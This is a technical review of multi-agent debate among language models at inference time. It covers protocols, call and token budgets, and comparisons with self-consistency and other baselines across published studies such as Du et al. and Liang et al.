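# Multi-agent debate at inference time: debaters, judges, call budgets and fair comparison

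## What debate at inference time is and how its cost is counted

Multi-agent debate answers a question with several calls to large language models instead of one. Several instances of a model, or several different models, first answer the question independently. Each then receives the others' responses and produces either a revised answer or an argument for its original one. After a few such rounds, a vote or a judge determines the final answer. This happens at inference time, when a trained model is in use, and no weights change. The method requires only the ability to send text to a model and receive text back.

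The best-known early version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, who mostly had three copies of one chatbot model read and revise one another's answers. The literature has grown quickly since. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a systematic survey by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), collected 14 studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, with the last search in July 2025. The survey counted a method as debate only if two or more AI agents discussed the same task and could put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excluded one-way feedback and single models reflecting on their own drafts.

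Several calls to a model often give a better answer than one call, even if the calls never interact. Whether debate "works" therefore depends a good deal on which method it is compared with and how the compute used by each is counted.

### The parts of a debate

A debater (most papers say "agent") is one model instance that answers the question and then revises or argues after seeing the others' messages. N is the number of debaters. In a same-model team, the debaters are copies of one model and differ only because their output is partly random or because the designer gives them different instructions. A mixed team uses different models. Some designs also use a critic, a debater that judges another's proposed answer instead of proposing its own.

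Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) describe the standard protocol in full in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. At step t = 0 each debater receives only the question. At each later step t = 1, …, T it receives the question again, along with its own message and those of the other N − 1 debaters from step t − 1, and writes a new message. The team's answer is the one that most debaters give at step T. A message usually contains the reasoning along with the answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 study of debate across eight datasets, the debaters also passed on a confidence score.

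Debates can differ in which debaters read each other's responses. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents these connections as a graph and compares three layouts. In the decentralized layout, which other authors call "fully connected", every debater reads every other. In the sparse layout, each debater reads only some of its peers. In the centralized layout, a central agent reads the peers' responses and writes the updated response for each round.

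Debates also differ in the order of speaking. Under simultaneous talk, all debaters write at once from the previous round's messages, so the calls within a round can run in parallel. Under sequential talk, debaters take turns, and later speakers see what earlier ones have written in that round. This lets an argument develop before the round ends, but Motger and colleagues warn that early contributions can anchor later ones, and few studies control for the order.

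The aggregation rule turns the last messages into one answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds three main rules: a majority vote, a judge's decision, and consensus, which Tillmann defines as no debater disagreeing with the proposed answer. A judge is a model or person who reads the debate and picks the answer, rules on a claim, or decides whether to continue. Debaters may never reach consensus, so almost all the systems in Tillmann's review stop after a fixed number of iterations, called a depth cap. In recursive debates, where a disputed claim opens a smaller debate about part of it, the cap limits the number of levels instead.

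Suppose three debaters start with the answers A, A and C, and C is right. If one of the first two switches to C because of the exchange, that is a corrective flip, and it makes the majority vote correct. If the third debater switches from C to A, that is a harmful flip. Conformity means changing an answer to match peers, whether or not they are right. The value the exchange adds beyond having three answers depends entirely on the balance of corrective and harmful flips.

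### Two traditions under one name

The word "debate" covers two research programmes with different aims. The older one begins with *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei for checking powerful AI systems. Du and colleagues distinguish their own method from this proposal, which they describe as having agents take turns supporting a claim while humans assess the debate and determine safety. Wynn and colleagues also trace debate to the problem of overseeing AI systems, where the exchange is supposed to reveal hidden contradictions to a judge. They describe the newer programme, which some authors call "deliberation", as an attempt to reach better answers by having models exchange their reasoning.

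What an experiment measures depends on the purpose of the debate. Debate meant to improve an answer succeeds if the final answer is right more often than the answer from a method that uses less compute. It can end in a vote, because each debater is free to switch to whichever answer looks best. Debate meant for oversight succeeds if a judge who is less capable or less informed than the debaters reaches the right verdict more often with the debate than without it. A vote among these debaters would be uninformative when each argues for an assigned side. The usual baseline for oversight is consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer before the judge.

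The two traditions still have much in common. Both limit the number of rounds and use compute on each call, and answer-improving debates often end with a judge too. Results about what judges can follow in a long exchange are therefore relevant to both.

### What debate competes with

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of using more computation on a question into parallel methods, which produce many outputs and combine them, and sequential methods, in which each step builds on the last. It classes debate as a hybrid because debate does both. Most alternatives to debate use only one of the two approaches.

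The simplest baseline is a single chain of thought: one call, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. One call no longer means a fixed or small amount of work. Reasoning models learn in training to decide for themselves how long to go on, which Zhang and colleagues call internal scaling, and they may spend thousands of thinking tokens on a hard question. (A token is the unit in which models read and write, often a word or part of one. Thinking tokens are those a model spends on intermediate reasoning, not counting the prompt and the final answer.)

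Self-consistency samples one model k times independently and takes the most common answer. This takes k calls and requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Du and colleagues left out the vote baseline when they tested biographies because free-text answers are harder to compare. When N agents use the same model, a vote on their first answers, before they read each other's, is self-consistency with k = N. Choi and colleagues define this vote as a debate with T = 0. Comparing a debate with that vote isolates the effect of the exchange, but the debate uses more calls than the vote's N.

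*Self-Refine* (2023) has one model write an answer, then repeatedly write feedback on it and revise it. With separate calls for feedback and revision, k cycles take 1 + 2k calls. On all seven tasks, people preferred the refined outputs to one-step outputs, and the refined outputs scored higher on automatic metrics. Task performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Self-refinement is a natural control for debate because the model reconsiders its answer without input from peers.

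Best-of-n with a judge draws n answers and has a judge pick one, which takes n + 1 calls. Zhang and colleagues split the success of any parallel method into coverage, the chance that at least one output is right, and aggregation quality, which determines whether the method chooses the right output. This baseline differs from self-consistency in how it aggregates. If one sample in nine is right and several of the others agree on a mistake, a majority vote loses the right answer, but a judge could still recognize it. However, a poor judge can reject a correct majority answer.

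*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the last baseline, mixture-of-agents, which stacks models in layers. After the first layer, each model reads all the previous layer's outputs and is instructed to evaluate them critically and synthesize them into a single better response. One model writes the final text. The default design has three layers drawn from the same six open models, with a single model in the last layer, for a total of 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls. The method doesn't use voting, so it suits open-ended requests. On a benchmark of 805 such requests, Wang and colleagues found that synthesis clearly outperformed best-of-n with a judge, where the same aggregator model picked one of the proposed answers.

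### Which round is the first?

Papers differ on whether the independent first answers count as a round. From here on, this report follows Wynn and colleagues and Choi and colleagues in calling the first answers round 0 and using T to count only the rounds after it. *Think More or Read More?*, a 2026 analysis of debate under a token budget, counts the same way and states that one revision round means two passes of generation.

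Many other papers count the initial answers as round 1. The eight-dataset study with confidence scores caps its debates at five rounds and has the debaters answer independently in the first, so its cap is T = 4. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, run three debaters for three rounds and correctly match them against nine independent samples, since the first round consists of initial answers and T = 2. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) calls its baseline without communication "Round 1". Even the code that Du and colleagues released sets the number of rounds to two for grade-school mathematics, counting the first answers, so three debaters make six calls. A reader who took "two rounds" to mean two rounds of revision would expect nine calls, overstating the number by half.

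### Calls, tokens and time

With the convention fixed, the number of calls is

N(1 + T) + judge calls + summary calls.

Three debaters who each give a first answer and then debate for two rounds make 3 × 3 = 9 calls. Five debaters doing the same make 5 × 3 = 15. A judge who reads the debate once at the end adds one call, and a judge who decides after every round whether to continue can add one per round. The call budget is the total number of calls allowed per question, including the judge's calls.

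Wynn and colleagues have each debater summarize each peer's message in a separate call when the peers' responses are too long for the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. With N debaters, this adds N(N − 1) calls per round. Three debaters and two rounds would need 12 extra calls, more than the nine in the debate itself.

Calls are the easiest cost to count, but a call count leaves out how much text the debaters read. If each message is m tokens long, then in a fully connected round each of the N debaters reads N − 1 messages, and the team reads about N(N − 1)m tokens of peer text. Going from three debaters to five more than triples this total, from 6m to 20m tokens a round. In a sparse layout, where each debater reads messages from only d peers, the total falls to Ndm, so five debaters who each read two peers take in 10m tokens.

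This assumes that debaters see only the previous round. If every prompt carries the whole transcript, reading also grows with the square of the number of rounds. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, derive the total. At round t there are Nt earlier messages, counting a debater's own, and N debaters read all of them, which makes N²mt tokens. Summed over the rounds from 1 to T, this comes to N²mT(T + 1)/2. (Wu and colleagues count the first answers as round 1, so their formula has R(R − 1) where this one has T(T + 1).)

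| Debaters N | Rounds T | Calls, without judge | Peer text read, last round only | Peer text read, whole transcript | Whole transcript, own messages included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 12m | 18m | 27m |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 40m | 60m | 75m |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 24m | 60m | 90m |
| 5 | 4 | 25 | 80m | 200m | 250m |

If each message is 300 tokens and only the last round is shown, the first case means 3,600 tokens of peer text and the second means 12,000. The second and third rows both use 15 calls. A small team that runs more rounds processes less peer text than a larger team if old messages are dropped from the prompt, and at least as much if they are kept.

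Measurements show that the number of calls can badly understate a debate's cost. In *GroupDebate* (2024), adding three rounds after the first answers of four debaters raised the number of debater calls fourfold, but token use rose 17-fold on grade-school mathematics and 29-fold on arithmetic. Wu and colleagues recorded about 59,000 tokens on grade-school mathematics for three debaters and four rounds after the first answers. By their formula, that corresponds to messages of roughly 660 tokens. The total covers the whole team and all rounds, while the longest single prompt would hold twelve messages, or just under 8,000 tokens. The total determines the cost, and the longest prompt determines whether the debate fits in the context window. On competition mathematics, *GroupDebate* could not run a standard debate with six debaters beyond the second pass because the prompts exceeded the model's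 limit.

Designers can reduce how much text the models read by keeping only the last round or by making further calls to summarize the debate. *GroupDebate* splits the team into small groups that debate internally and exchange only summaries, which cut token use by up to 51.7%. Wu and colleagues turn the transcript into an image and feed it through a vision encoder, which cut the 59,000 tokens to about 4,500, though they first have to train a small adapter for each model.

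Every call also includes the question as input, which adds little when the question is short but can account for most of the tokens when it is long. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a debate of seven calls on questions with about 2,000 tokens of background used some 14,000 input tokens per question and only 518 output tokens. Nearly all of the input was the same background, repeated in each call. Reasoning models shift the balance toward output because they write so much. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, *The Cost of Consensus* reports 1,811 tokens per question for a single reasoning model, 12,461 for debaters who corrected themselves in isolation, and 22,346 for debate. The isolated debaters also revised their answers, so comparing debate with them gives a better measure of the tokens added by communication than comparing it with the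 single model.

In a matched-budget comparison, both methods may spend the same amount of a resource, which must be named and can be calls, tokens, time or money. Ferreira and colleagues matched nine debate calls with nine independent samples. The debate generated only 1.06 times as much text, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens when the text the models read was also counted. This is about what we would expect from the formulas. If the question is short, nine samples process about 9m tokens, while a debate that keeps its whole transcript writes 9m and reads 27m, for a total four times as large. A longer question lowers the ratio. The debate also took 1.6 times as long, because each round has to wait for the one before, while independent samples can all run in one batch.

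### The designs most researchers use

The survey by Motger and colleagues describes a debate by its participants, how they interact, and how they reach agreement. Its 141 studies contain 151 distinct debate designs, since some studies tried more than one.

| Design choice | Most common | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Models in one debate | Same model throughout, 81.5% | Different models, 27.8% |
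| Who reads whom | Fully connected, 72.2% | Chain, star, tree or other network, 23.2% |
| Layout over time | Fixed, 88.7% | Changes during the debate, 9.9% |
| Order of speaking | Simultaneous, 47.0% | Sequential, 42.4% |
| What debaters pass on | Full messages, 86.1% | Summaries, 10.6% |
| Who decides | The debaters together, 52.3% | A judge, 39.1% |
| Rule for the final answer | Majority vote, 46.4% | Consensus, 20.6% |

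Motger and colleagues calculate the last row over the 97 designs that specify a rule, and the rows above it over all 151. The first row totals more than 100% because some designs were tried both with one model and with several. The other rows total less than 100% because the table leaves out rarer options and some studies do not specify every choice. The shares show how common each option is in research published up to mid-2025, not which design performs best.

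In a typical debate, identical models read each other's full text and the majority answer wins. The amount of reading is at the high end of the range, N(N − 1)m, with no summaries to shorten m. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field settled on this design by convention. The few studies that tried sparser layouts found that they could match full connection with less compute. Most papers do not report token use or running time alongside accuracy.

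## Three copies of a model that read and revise

The most common design in the survey by Motger and colleagues is essentially the one Du and colleagues published in 2023. They ran it mainly on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, usually with three debaters and one round of revision (T = 1), which takes six calls. That model is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the protocol.

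### The protocol step by step

In round 0, each debater receives the same prompt and answers alone. For a sum, the prompt contains the expression and an instruction to put the answer at the end of the response. For a word problem, it also contains instructions to include an explanation and to write the final number in a fixed format so that a program can find it.

In round 1, a program pastes the other two debaters' full responses into a new prompt for each debater. The prompt for sums labels these responses "opinions from other agents" and includes instructions to use them "carefully as additional advice" and give an updated answer. It has no instruction to look for mistakes or defend the first answer. The debater's first response stays in the conversation, so the debater can compare it with the other two.

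Further rounds repeat this step. The code that Du and colleagues released never deletes anything from a debater's conversation, so from round 2 onwards each prompt contains the whole transcript. For the final vote, a program extracts the answer from each debater's last message.

When Du and colleagues removed the reasoning from the messages and passed on only the peers' final answers, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

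### One sum followed through the rounds

One of their published transcripts concerns the sum 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12. The right answer is 4 + 138 + 24 − 288 = −122. In round 0 one debater replies −244 with no working, while another does the multiplications first and gets −122. In round 1 the first debater is shown that working, repeats the steps and changes its answer to −122. The second keeps its answer and explains the order of operations.

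The transcript shows only two debaters. Suppose a third leaves out the 24 and gets −146, a wrong answer that Du and colleagues also recorded on this sum. The table tracks all three through two debates on the sum. The first has a corrective flip, and the second, which is invented, has a harmful flip.

| | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Debater 3 | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective flip, round 0 | −244 | −122 | −146 | −244, by the tie rule |
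| Corrective flip, round 1 | −122 | −122 | −146 | −122 |
| Harmful flip, round 0 | −122 | −122 | −146 | −122 |
| Harmful flip, round 1 | −122 | −146 | −146 | −146 |

In the first debate, all three answers differ at round 0. The released code settles such ties by taking the first debater's answer, which is wrong in this case. One debater switching to the correct answer is enough to create a correct majority. In the second debate, the majority is already correct before the debaters read each other's messages. Debater 3's message contains the line 4 + 138 − 288 = −146, where the arithmetic is correct but a term is missing. If debater 2 accepts this line, the majority becomes wrong.

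Real harmful flips look much like this. In another transcript, the question is how many people attended a concert if a report of 48 overstated the number by 20%. One debater correctly solves 1.2x = 48 to get 40. The other subtracts 20% from 48, gets 38.4 and rounds it to 38. After the exchange, the first debater switches to the second one's method, and both give 38 as their final answer.

A vote could have produced either outcome by chance, given the right mixture of first answers. A third kind of case is harder to explain by voting. Asked to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, three debaters first answered 236, −214 and 210, but after reading one another's responses all three gave the correct answer, 160. Du and colleagues take such cases as evidence that debate does more than amplify a right answer that one of the debaters already had. However, the debaters also had a second attempt at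 the sum, so these cases alone cannot separate the effect of reading the other responses from that of trying again.

### The reported gains

The experiments covered six tasks: sums of the kind above, grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, MMLU questions, writing short biographies of computer scientists, choosing a good chess move, and naming a legal one. Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer, with one round of self-reflection by a single model, and with a majority vote over independent answers.

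| Task | Single answer | Self-reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | none | 73.8 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

Chess move quality is a score from the engine Stockfish, and the other rows are percentages. Debate came first on every task. These figures are from the 2024 conference version of the paper, in which the vote uses six answers to match the debate's six calls. The vote scored 69% on arithmetic in the 2023 preprint and 75% in the conference version, and the increase cut debate's lead on that task by nearly half.

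Two further controls favoured debate. An ensemble of models that each reflected on their own answer scored 76.0% on arithmetic and 65.0% on MMLU. These scores were close to the plain vote's and well below debate's, so revising without seeing other models' answers did not account for the gain. Ten debaters that each answered and then revised once, using 20 calls in total, also beat a vote over 50 independent answers by four points on each of arithmetic, grade-school mathematics and MMLU.

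The weak point is the small samples, with only a hundred questions each for arithmetic, grade-school mathematics and MMLU. On grade-school mathematics, debate beat the vote by four questions, and the standard error of each score was almost as large. Du and colleagues repeated that task on two more samples, and debate won by five points and by eight. These repeats make luck a less likely explanation, but the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

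### The same number of responses

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the grade-school mathematics experiment with the same prompts and the same version of GPT-3.5, but with two important changes: they used the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems and gave self-consistency as many responses as the debate.

| Responses per question | Self-consistency | Debate with three debaters |
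|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (single answer) | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (T = 1) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (T = 2) |

Debate scores 0.7 points higher than a vote over three answers, but 2.1 points lower than a vote over six and 5.2 points lower than a vote over nine. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 1.4 points, so the deficit at six could be chance, while the deficit at nine almost certainly isn't. The second round of revision used three more calls without improving the score, whereas three more independent samples raised the self-consistency score by almost three points.

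The results of the two experiments are closer than their conclusions are. Du and colleagues measured 77.0% for a single answer and 85.0% for debate, and Huang and colleagues measured 76.7% and 83.2% with the same number of calls. The experiments differ more on the vote over six answers, which scored 81.0% on the hundred problems and 85.3% on the full set. The original finding that debate beats a vote depended on the 81.0% score, which has a standard error of 3.9 points.

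On the full test set, six answers generated without any communication produced a slightly larger rise than the first reported rise from 77% to 85%, so that result was no longer clear evidence that models benefit from criticizing one another's reasoning. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as a way of reaching consistency across several generations, with the model doing the voting that self-consistency does by counting. They argued that an experiment meant to show that models correct their reasoning through debate should exclude the effect of selecting among several answers.

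They also found that when GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to GSM8K problems without outside information, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% over two rounds, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model that cannot tell whether its own reasoning is sound may have similar trouble with a peer's. There is also a statistical reason to expect debate to do worse than self-consistency. Self-consistency with nine responses counts nine independent attempts, while the debate counts only the three final messages. Those messages are all based on the same three first attempts, so a mistake shared at the start can carry through to every vote.

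Still, treating debate as another form of voting doesn't easily explain why some teams started wrong and finished right, or why accuracy dropped when debaters saw answers without reasoning. Both sets of findings make sense if the exchange corrects some errors but has a smaller net benefit than using the same calls for fresh samples. Later experiments directly separated the effect of the vote from that of the exchange, and others repeated the nine-call comparison with different teams.

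The test was also narrow. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) object that it covered only grade-school mathematics and did not look for the most efficient combination of debaters and rounds. On a broader benchmark, they found that debate slightly outperformed self-consistency at comparable compute.

Equal numbers of responses don't mean equal token use, either. Du and colleagues measured 524 generated tokens per grade-school problem for debate and 660 for the vote over six answers, but these counts leave out the peer text that the debaters read, which here is about as long as everything the team writes. If input were counted too, debate would use more tokens than the vote, so matching by responses if anything favored debate.

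### What the protocol leaves open

The published method takes the majority answer if debaters still disagree, but three debaters can finish with three different answers. The released code then picks the first answer in the list. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) breaks such ties at random in its majority-vote baseline. Both rules rely on a single debater for the questions that divide the team most. For grade-school mathematics, Du and colleagues' scoring script also marks the team's answer correct if it contains no readable number. This should happen very rarely, because the script accepts any number in a message.

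Majority voting does not work for free text, and the protocol has no rule for choosing which debater's version is the team's answer. The script for biographies scores every debater's final text and averages the results, so it does not need to choose one. That is adequate for an experiment, but a user who wants one biography would still need a judge or a further call to merge the texts.

Du and colleagues also found that models struggled to process the full context as debates grew, and suggested summarizing the peers' responses before passing them on. With three debaters, this raised accuracy from 85.0% to 87.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU. On a hundred questions, each gain is about two more correct answers, so it is safer to conclude that the summaries did no visible harm. A summary can also omit the step that would have exposed an error.

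The debaters usually agreed by the end of debate, although the protocol doesn't require it. Agreement was about 89% on arithmetic, grade-school mathematics and MMLU. The rate depended on the prompt and on how the model was trained. After three rounds on grade-school mathematics, agreement was 96.1% when the prompt gave more weight to the peers' opinions and 92.3% when it treated them as additional advice, which also led to better final accuracy. On MMLU questions, copies of a Llama model tuned on human preferences reached 100% agreement after debate, compared with 74.3% for the untuned model.

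Agreement is a poor signal that a debate has succeeded. In one transcript, on a problem about two people's socks and dishes, both debaters start with a total of 120 instead of 180 because each leaves out one person's socks. They endorse each other's solution in both later rounds, and a rule that stopped at consensus would have accepted 120 immediately.

### Why it remains the standard form

Later researchers have kept the protocol despite these gaps, partly because it is easy to reproduce. The code is public, each task needs one starting prompt and one revision prompt, and N and T describe most of an experiment. This makes it a convenient starting point for testing a single change, such as using a different model for each debater or limiting who reads whom. Wunderlich and colleagues still used it as their version of debate in a 2026 comparison of four ways of using extra compute. *The Cost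 of Consensus* describes debate by exchange and vote as widely deployed.

The debate protocol has also become a component of other methods. Subramaniam and colleagues used debates to generate training data for specialized copies of a model, and kept the original protocol as a baseline. Their debate with GPT-3.5 scored 83.3% on 500 grade-school problems, and their majority vote scored 81.2%. The vote used three answers and the debate used at least six calls, so the gain of about two points could have come from the exchange or from the additional calls.

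## Two opposed debaters and a judge who decides

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) proposed a more combative design in the same month as Du and colleagues, whose prompts do not ask debaters to object to one another. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, one debater has instructions to disagree, and a judge decides the answer.

### How the protocol runs

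An opening prompt describes a debate competition and says the debaters need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer. The affirmative side answers first. The negative side reads that answer along with the instruction "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and a request for its own reasons and answer. The judge then ends the debate if it decides the exchange has produced a correct solution. Otherwise, the debaters continue with the full history in their prompts. After three rounds, the judge has to extract an answer from the transcript.

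Only the affirmative side answers without first seeing its opponent's answer, so there is no proper round 0 and no set of independent answers to vote on. The shortest debate takes three calls, one for each debater and one for the judge. A debate that reaches the cap takes six debater calls and at least three judge calls. Most debates on the translation task ended after one round. When Liang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, translation scores were highest at one round, but even those were lower than when the judge could end the debate.

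In one published debate, the question is the average speed of Alice, who walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s. The affirmative side averages the two numbers and gets 2 m/s. The negative side objects that the question can't be answered without the length of the hill. Both first messages are wrong, but the objection turns the debate toward distances. The negative side then calls the length of each leg d, so Alice covers 2d in d + d/3 = 4d/3 seconds, and her average speed is 1.5 m/s. The judge rules for the negative side.

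### Why one side has to disagree

Liang and colleagues wanted to fix a problem with self-reflection they called "degeneration of thought". Once a model is confident in an answer, further reflection yields no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They had models reflect or debate for five rounds and marked by hand whether each step disagreed with the one before. Models reflecting alone rarely disagreed with their previous step. A second debater provides outside feedback, and the instruction to disagree counters the model's tendency to keep its first answer.

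The paper offers two measurements as evidence. Human raters found that 29.0% of translations went against common sense after self-reflection and 24.8% after debate. A score for how much two successive translations differ in wording was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate. The second result is weaker than it looks, because for debate the score compares the two sides' translations, and a debater told to disagree will choose different words whether or not it has a better idea.

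Liang and colleagues tried four opening prompts, ranging from full consensus to disagreement on every point. Good translations required some disagreement, but the prompt that demanded the most, under which debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time, did not produce the best ones.

### The original results

One test used 200 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% when asked directly, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%. The other test used 1,000 ambiguous Chinese sentences that are easy to mistranslate, and professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5. For sentences with an ambiguous word, debate raised GPT-3.5's rating from 3.14 to 3.78, above GPT-4's 3.41. On the two groups with ambiguous grammar, GPT-3.5 with debate beat GPT-4 by only 0.04 and 0.02.

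The lead over self-consistency amounts to 15 puzzles, and that baseline may have been weak. Its description doesn't give the number of samples, and the stated temperature for the experiments is 0, where repeated samples hardly differ and a vote adds little. The choice of tasks also favored the protocol, because a debater who always contradicts a model's first answer does little harm when that answer is usually wrong.

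### One sentence in the prompt

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested Liang and colleagues' protocol on more ordinary questions. Using GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, they compared seven methods, including Du and colleagues' debate, self-consistency and Medprompt, an ensemble method without debate. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 US medical licensing exam questions, the best configuration of Liang and colleagues' protocol scored 58%, the lowest of the seven. A single model scored 60%, Du and colleagues' protocol 64% and Medprompt 65%. Averaged over all datasets, the judge's final answer was less accurate than the affirmative side's opening answer. Smit and colleagues attribute this drop to the negative side contradicting answers that were already right.

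They then added one sentence to the negative side's prompt: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". On 376 of the exam questions, varying X from 0 to 100 improved accuracy by about 15%. With X at 90, the protocol went from last place to first on the full MedQA set, ahead of Medprompt. The same sentence improved Du and colleagues' protocol by about 5% and hardly affected a third debate method, ChatEval. The 90% setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for the open model Mixtral. But on a 50-question version of Liang and colleagues' puzzles, strong disagreement worked better.

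GPT-3.5's first answer is right on about a quarter of the puzzles and about 60% of the medical questions, so automatic disagreement would mostly challenge wrong answers on the puzzles but right ones on the medical questions. A ranking of untuned methods therefore partly measures how well each method's default settings suit the dataset.

Tuning only one method creates the opposite bias. Smit and colleagues describe the 376 questions as a subset of MedQA, so they seem to have chosen X partly on questions that also counted toward the final score. They tried only a few sampling settings for Medprompt, the method that the tuned protocol overtook. Before they introduced the agreement sentence, they ran a fairer test, choosing each method's settings on two datasets and scoring it on a third. On medical questions, only Liang and colleagues' protocol scored below a single model. On the other datasets,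 every method except that protocol and self-consistency scored below a single model.

The winning version is also questionable as evidence about debate, because a negative side that agrees 90% of the time is closer to giving a second opinion than to arguing the opposite case.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied how agreeable each side was, using eight prompts that ranged from blunt independence to flattery. These debates had no judge. The worst teams usually had only very agreeable debaters, and the best often combined an agreeable debater with a contrary one. The gap between the best and worst pairings reached 5.9 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Some of that gap is due to chance, because Yao and colleagues picked the highest and lowest scores from dozens of pairings tested on the same questions.

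### Vote, consensus, confidence or judge

Of the designs in Motger and colleagues' survey that specify a decision rule, 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments and settle the answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven rules that need no judge: four kinds of vote and three levels of consensus. Under the voting rules, three debaters talk for three rounds and then vote on one another's solutions, while under the consensus rules the debate stops as soon as enough of them agree.

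With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks and 2.8 points lower on knowledge tasks. The results for the 70-billion-parameter version are quite different. In the table, the first three tasks test knowledge and the last three test reasoning.

| Task | 8B, vote | 8B, consensus | 70B, vote | 70B, consensus | 70B, single chain of thought |
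|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Two thirds of the 13.2-point average comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. The small model failed to follow the MuSR prompt when it answered alone or used consensus. The large model followed the prompt, and the gap disappeared. The only other large difference is on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. With the small model, voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus did better on the unanswerable ones. With the large model, a single chain of thought beat both voting and consensus on four of the six tasks.

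Voting rules also used more compute than consensus rules, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42. One voting rule, which let debaters approve as many answers as they liked, reached no decision on 59% of MMLU questions because the models approved nearly every answer. The averages in the table exclude this rule.

Bilgin, As Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, made a cleaner comparison by applying five rules to the same debates. Under the early majority rule, a debate stops after any round in which more than half the debaters agree, while unanimous consensus requires all of them to agree. Under the confidence rule, the debate runs for all five rounds, and the answer with the highest average confidence is chosen, based on debaters' own ratings from 1 to 5.

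Stance entropy stops the debate when the answers are sufficiently concentrated. If pᵢ is the share of debaters who back answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy H of the debaters' answers is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the answers scatter. The debate ends when H falls below H_max(1 − e^(−0.14N)), where N is the number of debaters and H_max is the entropy if all options were equally popular. With four options and three debaters, the threshold is 0.69 bits, so the debate continues after a 2–1 split, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. With seven debaters, the threshold rises to 1.25 bits, so a 4–3 split (0.99 bits) ends the debate but a 4–2–1 split (1.38 bits) does not, although the leading answer has four votes in both.

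Under the judge rule, GPT-5-mini reads the debate only if the debaters still disagree after the first round. It scores each argument on eight criteria, such as factual grounding and handling of counterarguments, and the answer with the best average score leads. It scores the arguments again after the second round, and if the leader has changed, a majority rule decides. The table gives accuracy on 100 MMLU questions with five debaters, averaged over five runs.

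| Debaters | Single model | Early majority | Consensus | Stance entropy | Confidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 59.2 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 77.4 |
| These three models mixed | – | 76.0 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 |

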